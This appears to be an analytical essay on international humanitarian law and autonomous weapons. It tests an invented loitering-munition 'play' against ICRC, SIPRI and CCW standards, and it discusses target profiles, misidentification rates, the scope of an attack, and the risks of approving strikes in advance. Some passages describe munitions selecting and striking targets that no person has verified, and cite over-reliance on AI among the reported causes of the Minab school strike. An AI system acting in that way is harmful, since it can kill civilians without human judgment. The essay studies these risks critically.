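The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the ban on targeting people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations against civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Its proposed rule covers any weapon that a person's presence can trigger and any target profile that represents a person. The example play passes because its profile describes launchers, even though a strike may kill the crew. It might fail if a designer programmed the munitions to use the crew's body heat to tell a working launcher from a decoy.

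The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become targets only because of how they are used. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back on its ordinary route by the time a munition strikes it. Rocket launchers meet the restriction. If an officer changed the target profile to trucks carrying ammunition, the play would probably no longer meet it, since the same truck could be carrying flour the next day.

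In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, summarizes a recent ICRC position paper whose legal reasoning applies directly to approval in advance. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Users must therefore be satisfied at activation that every possible strike, across the whole area and period, will be lawful. In the example play, up to four attacks would begin at 06:40. The ICRC's strict limits are meant to make such a broad assessment realistic.

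Sari argues that nobody can complete this assessment at activation if the weapon chooses its own target. The duty to verify a target requires people to gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the object is a lawful target, and confirm that it is the object they are about to strike. By 06:40 the commander and the operator can have decided that launchers are lawful targets and set how closely an object must match the profile. They cannot confirm that the object a munition will find at 07:12 is a launcher and not, to use Sari's example, an ice-cream van, so the machine has to do that. Sari concludes that if the law reserved every such determination to humans, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a position the ICRC itself does not take.

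The ICRC has a partial answer to Sari's argument. If only launchers could match the target profile, a commander can know that every match will be lawful without knowing which launcher a munition will find. That condition could hold on an empty plain, but hardly in a valley where lorries carrying drainpipes to a building site could also match the profile. Sari's argument is therefore strongest where civilians live and work.

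Sari sees three options for the duties that remain after activation. The munition could hand the decision back to a person, which would lose the speed autonomy was meant to provide. It could make the legal assessment itself, but it is widely agreed that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it could break off whenever a strike would raise a question it cannot handle. The last option would suit the example play best, though munitions that held fire near any house or civilian vehicle would miss many launchers, and an enemy would soon learn to park launchers near them.

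### The SIPRI framework

In June 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC published a joint report that sorts control measures into three groups. The first limits the weapon's targets, its effects, and how long and how far it operates, and also includes fail-safes. The second controls the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out of the area or using the weapon only where there are none. The third concerns human-machine interaction, so that a person can supervise the weapon and step in when necessary.

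The framework is practical because measures in one group can compensate for weakness in another. A weapon that nobody can recall might be acceptable in a small, empty area for a few minutes, while one used near a town would need close supervision. The example play relies heavily on limits on the weapon. It does little to control the environment, since its exclusions protect two listed sites and the commander has not cleared or warned anyone in the remaining 18.4 km². When the link fails, the play also loses the third kind of control. The framework doesn't specify how much of one kind compensates for a lack of another, so it can be used to find the play's weaknesses but not to decide whether the approval is acceptable.

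### The Geneva draft

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. A Group of Governmental Experts works on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). From 2024 to 2026 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text" of possible rules. The November 2024 version would ban the use of such weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Article 36 (2025) praised the text for combining a duty to ensure control with a prohibition on weapons that lack it.

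The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) kept the duty without that explicit ban. It says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. Human Rights Watch complained that this did not make clear that a lack of control warranted a prohibition. It also regretted the deletion of a passage requiring effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

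The draft then lists measures that states "should" take, several of which correspond to settings in a play. They include limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", though the draft sets no maximum for any of them. A weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. People should also be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" it should have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralizes it. The "and/or" means that a munition that disarms itself could comply even if nobody can call it back.

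Another measure calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean either that a person must be accountable for the assessment or that a person must carry out every part of it. The commander in the example play can meet the requirement on the first reading, but Sari's argument implies that nobody who approves a class of targets in advance could meet it on the second.

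The group changed the text before adopting it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The key phrase became "control and human judgment", which Britain and Israel supported. During the final week, the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked colleagues to put the limit on the number of engagements back in the draft. The ICRC also found neither a ban on targeting people nor a restriction to military objectives by nature in that summer's draft. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons, explaining that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations and "should" risked weakening existing duties, according to another United Nations transcript.

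In a late clarification before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood the phrase "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, it means a group that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they approve only a class of targets and the system decides which objects to engage, the weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous one. This agrees closely with the Pentagon's 2023 definition, and the weapon in the example play counts as autonomous under both. That does not make the play unlawful under the Geneva text, but it does mean that the text's paragraphs on control apply.

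Just before the text was adopted without a vote, Türkiye said for the record that it read the text as neither ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorized, nor requiring constant direct control in every phase of use. This interpretation would strongly support a government that wanted to defend play approval, although it does not bind other states.

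### The example play against the three standards

The results below apply to the invented settings. The Geneva rows use the draft of December 2025.

| Standard | Requirement | Result for the example play |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | No unpredictable weapons | Undetermined: depends on how the munitions performed in realistic tests |
| ICRC | No targeting of people | Passes: the profile describes launchers |
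| ICRC | Only military objectives by nature | Passes: launchers qualify |
| ICRC | Limits on duration, area and scale | Undetermined: the play has all three, but the ICRC sets no figures |
| ICRC | Limits on situations of use | Undetermined: nobody has shown that the area is free of civilians |
| ICRC | Supervision and timely intervention | Passes while the link holds, then fails |
| SIPRI and ICRC | Limits on the weapon | Passes on targets, time and area; fail-safe undetermined |
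| SIPRI and ICRC | Control of the environment | Undetermined: only two sites have exclusions |
| SIPRI and ICRC | Human-machine interaction | Passes while the link holds, then fails |
| GGE on LAWS | Effects that users can anticipate and limit | Undetermined: depends on tests and on what else is in the area |
| GGE on LAWS | Limits on targets, duration, area and engagements | Passes: the play sets all four |
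| GGE on LAWS | Timely deactivation or a self-deactivation mechanism | Passes while the link holds, then undetermined |
| GGE on LAWS | Human assessment of legal obligations | Undetermined: depends on which reading states adopt |

The play does best on requirements that a commander can satisfy by entering a number, and the standards rarely set a maximum for that number. Most undetermined results concern facts outside the settings, such as the munitions' test record or the people living in the valley. The play fails most clearly after the link is lost, where the ICRC demands stricter supervision than the Geneva draft does.

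### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's parties met for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. They had to decide what to do with the text the expert group had adopted. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

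Many governments wanted something similar. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the remaining disputes. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate, and Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments. Panama also supported negotiating a new protocol. It doubted that the group was worth keeping just to repeat ten years of discussion, and proposed at most five days of meetings a year in that case. France could accept negotiations too, but offered to work on a compromise.

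Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States was less direct. It asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, so that the group could explain in more detail how existing law applies. India wanted deliberations to continue and warned against stigmatizing new technology. Türkiye had already said in the expert group that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. China called for a mandate acceptable to all, without saying whether it should lead to a treaty.

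The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews, a Turkish news channel, reported that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

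LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reports by The Guardian and the Associated Press, says that Russia obstructed stronger limits by drawing out the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 states favored a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a few objections blocked the mandate they wanted.

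Other counts of support measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. The ICRC reported that 163 states supported an October resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee calling for negotiations on "an instrument". This largest count is the weakest evidence of support for a treaty because a government can support an instrument without agreeing that it should be binding.

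No binding treaty yet defines how much human control an autonomous weapon requires. Existing law still binds the commander in the example play, but no treaty specifies how large the area may be, how long one approval may last, or whether the munitions must stop when the link fails. The expert group could propose answers by 2028. They would be adopted only if none of the 128 parties objected, and some parties have already said that existing law is enough.

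## How precisely the play describes its targets

Under both the Pentagon's directive and the Geneva text, the example play counts as an autonomous use of force because the commander approves a class of objects. Neither document limits how loosely that class may be defined. The machine is left with more to decide as the commander's approval widens from one launcher at known coordinates, to a column of launchers on a road, to anything in 20 km² that looks like a launcher to a sensor.

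### From one launcher to any launcher

The last step in verifying a target is to confirm that the weapon is about to strike the intended object. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls this step individuation.

When the commander picks out one launcher in the imagery and sends a munition to its coordinates, the munition needs no description of a launcher. People have already verified the target before launch, including which launcher to strike. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) calls this applying force to a "where and when", as guns and ordinary bombs do, and contrasts it with applying force to a "what". The munition would hit a bus that had since parked at those coordinates, but the error would be in the planners' information, not in a judgment made by the machine.

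A commander may instead approve a group that a person has seen. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes two-stage munitions for use against concentrated targets. A carrier releases guided submunitions over the group, and each submunition picks its own target. If five launchers stand in a tight column on a road, it matters little which one each submunition picks, because a person has already judged all five. The danger is that a submunition hits something else among them, such as a fuel seller's van. The Pentagon still treats this as human selection because the column is a "specific target group".

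In the example play, no one has seen any of the launchers. People have decided only the class and the profile, so the munitions must pick out each individual launcher, gather the latest information and assess whether it is good enough.

The risk depends partly on what the sensors can detect. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting. That signal defines the target class, so a correct match leaves little doubt about what the object is. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, uses software trained on images to recognize targets by their appearance, which is only a proxy for what makes an object lawful to attack. The example munitions have the same weakness, because an idle launcher in an orchard emits nothing that identifies it.

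The SPICE-250 also shows how easily a weapon can move from attacking a specific object toward attacking a class of objects. The operator normally assigns each bomb a particular target. The manufacturer has said that the user's policy determines whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else, and has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. The mission a commander approves might look the same before and after such a change.

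### Where a target profile fails

Article 36 defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. Landmines have some of the simplest profiles. A mine intended for enemy soldiers that explodes under any weight above 10 kg will also explode under civilians, animals and cars. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg reacts to fewer things, but a family car still sets it off. A profile for rocket launchers is more elaborate but has the same limitation, because its designer has also replaced a legal category, the military objective, with a pattern in sensor data.

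A commander needs to know what else fits the pattern a weapon uses to identify targets. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that recognizes the heat of vehicle engines in general. If testers try it only on armored vehicles, they may correctly tell commanders that it attacks armored vehicles but not that it could also attack buses. Machine learning makes this harder to check, since the objects that fool the software may look nothing like the target to a person.

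Decoys are built to match the target profile. A strike on a dummy launcher in an empty field breaks no rule, but it uses up one of the four engagements in the example play. Designers can tighten the profile to reject dummies, but then it will also reject some real launchers under camouflage nets.

Captured vehicles raise the risk of friendly fire. A launcher seized by friendly troops has the same shape and engine as before, so a munition cannot detect the change of ownership unless the new crew fits a marking or transponder that the munition's sensors can read. The same problem arises when both sides bought their launchers from the same supplier.

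A damaged target can also still match the profile after the reason for attacking it has gone. A launcher that burned an hour ago may still match by shape, although striking it would gain almost nothing. Even slight expected harm to villagers putting out the fire could make the strike excessive. Adding engine heat to the profile would exclude cold wrecks, but it would also exclude a working launcher that had been waiting with its engine off.

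Surrender is even harder to handle. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have clearly shown that they intend to surrender, are in enemy hands, or can't defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The launcher remains a military objective even after its crew climb down and raise their hands, so a munition that identifies only the vehicle will still dive on it and may kill the people beside it.

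A designer might respond by adding a second profile of things that should stop a strike, such as raised hands or an ambulance. Article 36 is wary of this. The law presumes that an object is civilian in cases of doubt, but a list of exceptions protects only the civilians who fit it. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and some have faded markings or none. If the enemy learned that a red cross stopped an attack, it would have reason to misuse the emblem. Article 36 accepts simpler cases, such as a ship's missile defense that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire. It also suggests that commanders should not count on such features when estimating civilian harm. That seems right for the example play. A commander who drew a larger boundary because the munitions could recognize ambulances might put more civilians at risk than the feature saved.

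### Launchers and people

The example play is easier to defend than one that hunts for enemy fighters because a rocket launcher is military by nature. It has no ordinary civilian use, so identifying it correctly settles most of the legal question. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used automated weapons mainly against such objects, especially missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians.

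Correctly identifying a person settles much less about whether an attack is lawful. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a guard or a farmer. A uniformed soldier may be a medic, whom the law protects, or may have stopped being a lawful target a minute ago, when a wound disabled him. Umbrello and Wood argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that whether a soldier is out of the fight depends on context. A profile based on shape, heat and movement leaves out most of that context.

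Sorting people by appearance also risks encoding a prejudice. Article 36 cites suggestions that American assessments of drone strikes assumed military-age men to be combatants, and warns that a designer might use the same assumption to choose targets. According to Sari, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejects this assumption as a basis for attack and requires more than age and sex. Article 36 also objects on moral grounds that the weapon reduces a person to data points before killing them, which better sensors would not change. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for a ban on autonomous attacks on people, but stresses that a ban alone would not deal with the other dangers of these weapons.

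Targeting launchers at least partly avoids the moral objection, because the munitions do not search for people. But even when a class of targets is lawful, an object that matches the profile may not belong to that class, and the ICRC (2026) notes that a user who relies on a generalized profile cannot determine in advance what the weapon will strike.

### What a kill box leaves to the pilot

American forces can already clear an area for attack in advance by establishing a kill box, a defined area in which commanders make it easier for aircraft to attack targets on the ground. ALSA, a US military center that writes doctrine shared by the services, published its first manual on kill boxes in June 2005. Inside a "blue" box, aircraft could attack without further coordination with the headquarters that had established it. "Purple" boxes combined such attacks with fire from the ground.

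A kill box resembles the example play in that a commander draws a boundary and permits several attacks inside it without hearing about each one. But while a blue kill box frees a pilot from checking again with headquarters before each attack, it does not make every vehicle inside the boundary a target.

The duty to identify the target comes from other rules. NATO targeting doctrine, as Sari describes it, requires positive identification before an attack on an approved target. The attacker must use eyesight, electronic sensors or other means to become reasonably certain that this particular object is a valid military objective. Under the Law of War Manual, attackers are also expected to confirm that the object is the intended target. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), the current American manual, has restricted distribution,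 so outsiders cannot check its exact wording on identification. But a kill box is a measure for coordinating fires, and it cannot cancel the legal duty to verify a target, whatever the manual's wording.

In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander during the siege of Sarajevo, international appeals judges held that the distinction between civilian and military must be made case by case, not by area. The defense had tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

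In the example play, the munition's match replaces the pilot's identification of the target. A pilot over the valley might see drainpipes on a truck and fly on. The operator might also notice them, if the munition sends back a picture in time, but the play does not require anyone to look. A defender of the play can cite kill boxes as a precedent for clearing an area for attack, but not for leaving out human identification of each target.

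### How many matches would be wrong

The value of that check depends heavily on how many other vehicles are in the area. Suppose, in the invented example, that the 20 km² area contains 5 launchers and 60 other trucks. The munitions recognize 90 percent of launchers and mistake 2 percent of other trucks for launchers. On average they will make 4.5 correct declarations (5 × 0.9) and 1.2 false ones (60 × 0.02), so about 21 percent of declarations will be wrong.

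If the same munitions fly on a market day with 200 other trucks on the roads, the launchers still produce 4.5 correct declarations, but the trucks now produce 4 false ones. About 47 percent of the declarations are wrong, although the software has not changed.

| Invented case | Correct declarations | False declarations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 launchers, 60 other trucks | 4.5 | 1.2 | 21 percent |
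| 5 launchers, 200 other trucks | 4.5 | 4.0 | 47 percent |

These figures are averages. They assume that the munitions examine every vehicle once, that they are equally likely to misidentify any truck, that error rates from testing hold in this valley, and that no person checks the matches. They count declarations and ignore the play's limit of four engagements. That limit would reduce the number of wrong strikes, but it would not reduce the expected share of wrong strikes if the munitions attack matches in a random order.

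The first assumption understates the risk of error. If all six munitions inspected every truck and made independent errors, the chance that at least one would mistake a given truck for a launcher would rise from 2 to about 11 percent. They would mistake nearly seven of the 60 trucks for launchers, compared with five launchers. The true figure would probably be lower, because different munitions are likely to mistake the same trucks. Still, the calculation supports Article 36's warning that repeated uses of an imperfect profile multiply the risk.

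States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Sari reports that Norway's manual requires it to be more likely than not that the target is lawful, while France requires "reasonable certainty". With 200 other trucks, 53 percent of declarations are correct, which barely meets the Norwegian standard and is hardly reasonable certainty. Above 225 other trucks, most declarations would be wrong. Sari doubts that any fixed threshold is right, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would cause. Even so, to tell whether the munitions meet any of these standards, a commander needs a rough count of the traffic as well as the munitions' 2 percent false-alarm rate.

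The commander can act on that count by moving the boundary away from a truck park or choosing an hour when the roads are empty. Designers can require a closer match before a strike, though the munitions will then miss more launchers. Any of these changes would reduce the chance of a mistaken strike more reliably than asking an operator to watch six aircraft at once.

### One attack or several

Whether one judgment of proportionality can cover every strike in a play depends on what the law counts as one "attack". *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, reports that lawyers understand the word to mean "combat action", which could describe a single shot or a day-long assault.

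Kwik (2024) argues in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* that imprecision about what counts as one attack explains much of the disagreement over autonomous weapons. The technology is unusable if every shot is an attack that a person must judge, but if everything after one activation is a single attack, a commander may authorize a great deal with one decision.

The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) gives an example from Kwik. At noon a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires 7 shots at 4 tanks. At 15:00 the commander sends it against 4 tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires 6 shots. Counting each shot as an attack gives 13 attacks, and counting each target gives 8. Kwik's method, which considers how close together the strikes are in time and space, gives 5. Presumably the platoon counts as one attack because its tanks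 were close together, while the 4 tanks on separate routes count as one each.

The same approach can be tried on a hypothetical outcome of the example play. Two munitions hit one launcher, and a third hits another launcher 50 m away a minute later. The fourth hits a launcher 3 km away at 07:25.

| What counts as one attack | Attacks in the invented outcome |
|---|---|
| Each shot | 4 |
| All shots at one target | 3 |
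| Shots close together in time and place | 2 |
| All shots at one type of target | 1 |
| Everything after one activation | 1 |

Whether a play counts as one attack or several can change the legal result. Suppose the distant launcher stands beside a house and the strike on it is likely to kill three civilians, while the other strikes endanger nobody. If the play is one attack, a lawyer may weigh the three deaths against the destruction of all three launchers. If the distant strike is a separate attack, the lawyer must weigh them against the destruction of that launcher alone. Besides saving the commander time, a broad definition of an attack therefore lets the military advantage from strikes that endanger nobody offset the civilian deaths expected from another.

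Article 36 wants a narrow unit partly because it believes the law requires a human judgment on each attack. For that requirement to mean anything, it argues, an attack needs limits in time, space and purpose. It says a weapon should not go "from attack to attack" without a new human decision, and commanders should not merge several distinct military objectives into one. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, hold that people need control over attacks at the tactical level as well as at higher levels. In their view, a general's approval of a whole campaign could not replace judgments about the fighting on the ground. Moyes, who also wrote *Target profiles*, was stricter in another 2016 paper, which Sari quotes. He required human legal judgment in connection with an attack on "that specific military objective at that time".

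The protocol gives this side some support. It forbids attacks "not directed at a specific military objective", a passage that *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes. It also classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. This rule shows that a commander cannot always treat several targets as one by drawing a line around them, although its drafters were thinking of area bombing, which differs from using six munitions that each aim at a vehicle.

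Those who favor a broader unit can point out that nobody asks an artillery commander to judge each shell in a barrage separately. When Britain and several other states ratified the protocol, they declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, adds that a weapon's software carries out a decision process that people specified earlier, so the decision to attack remains human. The law professor Marco Sassòli, whom Sari also cites, accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place as long as they set its parameters and make sure the machine has the information to apply them.

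The artillery comparison fits best when somebody has seen the target group. A battery commander who shells a known position has decided where the shells should land, but the approver of the example play does not know where any munition will strike. Sari argues that nobody can finish a proportionality judgment without a specific target, because the expected harm and the advantage both depend on what the target is and what surrounds it. A commander can partly avoid this problem by judging the worst case. If a strike anywhere inside the boundary would be proportionate, the launcher's location matters less, but few valleys with houses would meet that condition.

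Lawyers also disagree about when an attack starts. Sari, drawing on SIPRI (2021), lists three possible moments: when the weapon is activated and starts matching data, when it identifies a potential target, and when it selects the target for force. The ICRC uses the earliest of these moments and defines an attack narrowly, as a single strike.

Kwik's middle position fits the way soldiers talk about attacks, but it is hard to apply in advance. The play could contain one attack or four, depending on how far apart the launchers turn out to be, which the commander cannot know at 06:00. Designers could solve this by making the limits of a single attack a setting. For example, the munitions might attack again only within 300 m and five minutes of the first strike, and need a new human decision for anything farther away or later. One approval would then cover one cluster of launchers, wherever the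 munitions found it.

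## How long before the strike the approval is given

A commander approves a strike based on the facts as they appear at the time, but those facts may change before impact. In the example play, impact can come 90 minutes after approval.

The two hours between the 05:30 imagery and the last permitted strike consist of three delays. The commander approves the play 30 minutes after the imagery is taken, the munitions launch 40 minutes later, and they then search for up to 50 minutes. An intelligence staff can shorten the first delay by ordering another reconnaissance flight. A commander can shorten the second by launching sooner and the third by narrowing the search window.

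### How fast the picture ages

Suppose, in the invented example, that a launcher stands under a camouflage net all morning and that the 05:30 imagery shows no civilians near it. Civilian groups, such as a family in a car or some farm workers, come near the spot at random, on average 0.5 times an hour, and stay. If they arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the chance P that none has come after t hours is

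P = e^(−0.5t)

where e is about 2.718. At approval, half an hour after the imagery, P is 78 percent. It falls to 56 percent at launch (t = 1.17) and 37 percent at expiry (t = 2). The delays multiply: 78 percent for the aging before approval, 72 percent for the wait and 66 percent for the search together give 37 percent.

The formula does not include the time of approval. If the commander approved the play at 06:39 from the same imagery, the chance at launch would still be 56 percent. Approving later helps only if the commander learns something new before doing so.

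| Invented plan | Chance at launch | Chance at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery at 05:30, window 06:40 to 07:30 | 56 percent | 37 percent |
| Same imagery, window cut to 06:40 to 07:00 | 56 percent | 47 percent |
| Same imagery, window moved to 06:00 to 06:50 | 78 percent | 51 percent |
| New imagery at 06:35, original window | 96 percent | 63 percent |
| New imagery at 06:35, window cut to 06:40 to 07:00 | 96 percent | 81 percent |

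The last two rows assume that the new imagery also shows that the spot is clear and that somebody looks at it before launch. To keep the chance at 90 percent or better, every strike would have to come within about 13 minutes of the imagery.

If a munition is equally likely to find its launcher at any moment in the original window, the chance that the spot is still clear averages about 46 percent. With four strikes on four widely separated launchers, the chance that all four spots are still clear falls to about 4 percent, if arrivals and strike times are independent.

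A strike that endangers one family may still be proportionate, and a munition or an operator might detect the family in time, so these are not the odds of an unlawful strike. The result also depends on the invented arrival rate and on the assumption that people stay. If each group left after an hour on average (with exponentially distributed stays), the chance of finding the spot empty at 07:30 would rise to about 65 percent. However, a constant arrival rate probably understates the play's risk, since more people are on the roads at 07:30 than at 05:30.

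### What the law asks of those who plan or decide

Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, limit civilian harm and refrain from disproportionate attacks.

Governments disagreed about whom the phrase covers. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, recounts Switzerland's complaint that the phrase could burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations still wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. Jensen extends responsibility to the people who research, review and approve a weapon. On this reading, the writers and reviewers of the example play share responsibility with the commander. But this does not establish when each person must check, so everyone could do their part without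 anybody looking at the valley after 05:30.

Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, notes that the treaty article places verification at the planning or decision stage, but says that if time passes before the attack, the attacker must update the information in case the target has changed. Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, cites another scholar for this requirement, which the treaty does not state explicitly. If he is right, somebody should look at the valley again before 06:40, but the example play assigns no one to do this.

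Article 57(1) adds a duty of "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations that Jensen quotes, interprets "constant" as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, not just during preparation. Attackers also have a separate duty to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful.

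The duty to verify does not demand perfect results, but according to Quéguiner, commanders must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them and seek more information when in doubt. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time.

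This standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it does not let them ignore the delay. The information available to the commander at 06:00 includes the facts that a munition may strike at 07:30, that the imagery will then be two hours old, and that people will be traveling to work. Because proportionality depends on expected harm, the commander may rely on a reasonable forecast. It is unreasonable to assume that the valley will look the same at 07:30 as it did at 05:30.

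Early approval is also hard to reconcile with Article 57(3). When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to put civilians in least danger. A commander who gives approval before the launchers are found can't compare them, and the munitions may strike the first match they find.

The United States is not a party to the protocol, so its forces follow customary law and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. The exact wording of customary law on precautions is disputed. The manual's 2023 text, which Lawfare reproduces, requires decisions about targets to be made "in good faith based on the information available at the time" and to be consistent with the duty to take feasible precautions to verify the target. In an earlier version, the Pentagon said that no customary rule stopped commanders from acting in doubtful cases on the information available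 to them. American and British commanders now face much the same question about a play, which is whether a further check was feasible.

The acceptable time between approval and strike changes with technology. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* observes that the meaning of "feasible" has evolved to keep pace with new methods. The crew of an ordinary howitzer can't view the target from the shell just before it lands. A loitering munition with a camera and a working link may allow its operator to check the target at that point. As this check becomes easier, a play that omits it will be harder to defend.

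### Whether limits keep an early judgment valid

A play limits the area, the hours and the type of target, and its defenders can argue that the commander's judgment therefore remains valid. But the limits restrict only the munitions, so farm workers, passing drivers and the enemy can still change the facts the commander relied on, even while the play stays within those limits.

A boundary helps if it encloses a place where the relevant facts change slowly. If civilian groups came near the launcher once every 100 hours on average, instead of once every two hours, the chance that none had come by 07:30 would be 98 percent with the same imagery and window. The claim is therefore convincing for an empty desert or open sea, but for a farmed valley it needs evidence about traffic that the settings do not provide.

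The enemy can also make the forecast unreliable. A crew that hears munitions circling may drive its launcher between two houses. Arrivals near the launcher would then no longer be random, and the commander could learn little about the danger from past traffic.

### Missiles, bombs and loitering munitions

Armed forces already use weapons against targets that nobody will look at again before impact. Jensen describes a scenario by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof in which an F-16 pilot bombs an enemy position in bad weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target. The pilot relies on the cell's work and the aircraft's systems, and neither gathers intelligence nor performs a legal analysis. Jensen says such attacks happen all the time in modern warfare. If a delay between judgment and impact were enough to make an attack unlawful, much ordinary bombing and long-range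 artillery fire would be unlawful.

A cruise missile's flight time can lengthen the delay further. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 km/h, so it takes about an hour to reach a target 880 km away. Civilians can approach the target during the flight, just as they can approach a launcher during a play, and the same formula would describe the risk.

The comparison fails because the missile's planners know more than the commander of the example play. They have chosen the target, so they can study the building and those around it. They also know roughly when the missile will arrive and can pick an hour when the offices next door are empty. The commander knows only that any strike will fall somewhere in a 20 km² area during a 50-minute window.

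Even when a target's address is known, the intelligence about it can be out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation reporting that Pentagon investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI among the causes. The Pentagon had not released its report when the article was published, so much of the public account relies on unnamed officials.

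Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026) says that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds. By 2017, satellite images showed walls separating the school from a neighboring military compound. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Because the targeting data was years out of date, the missiles' flight time hardly mattered. An officer using the same database to approve the strike seconds before launch would have made the same mistake.

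Loitering munitions are a closer precedent because they search. The Harpy NG, a newer version of Israel's anti-radar weapon, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a source Jensen quotes. In the invented valley, the chance that no civilian group had come near a given spot after nine hours would be about 1 percent. The radar's signal keeps the Harpy's evidence about its target current, but the Harpy, like the example munitions, gets no updates about the people nearby.

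### The case for deciding early

Early approval gives people time to think. Quéguiner cites reports from the 2003 war in Iraq that American assessments of likely civilian harm usually worked rather well for pre-planned targets but not for "emerging" ones, which appear suddenly and must be struck quickly. Staff had too little time to assess emerging targets precisely, and the bombing was often disproportionate.

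During the 40 minutes before launch, a lawyer can question the exclusions and an analyst can say what else might look like a launcher. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision depends on the quality of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and possible alternative explanations. An analyst can discuss these with a commander at 06:00, but can hardly do so with an operator who has eight seconds to approve a dive.

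Deveraux (2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. Such a policy would count careful work done well before the strike, which a rule covering only the last few seconds would leave out.

The evidence from Iraq supports the example play less than it seems to. Staff can plan the play's area and timing, but nobody knows where its launchers are until a munition finds them, which makes them emerging targets. Quéguiner accepts that emerging targets call for a faster analysis using predetermined criteria, which fairly describes a play. He adds that even a fast procedure must allow for practical precautions.

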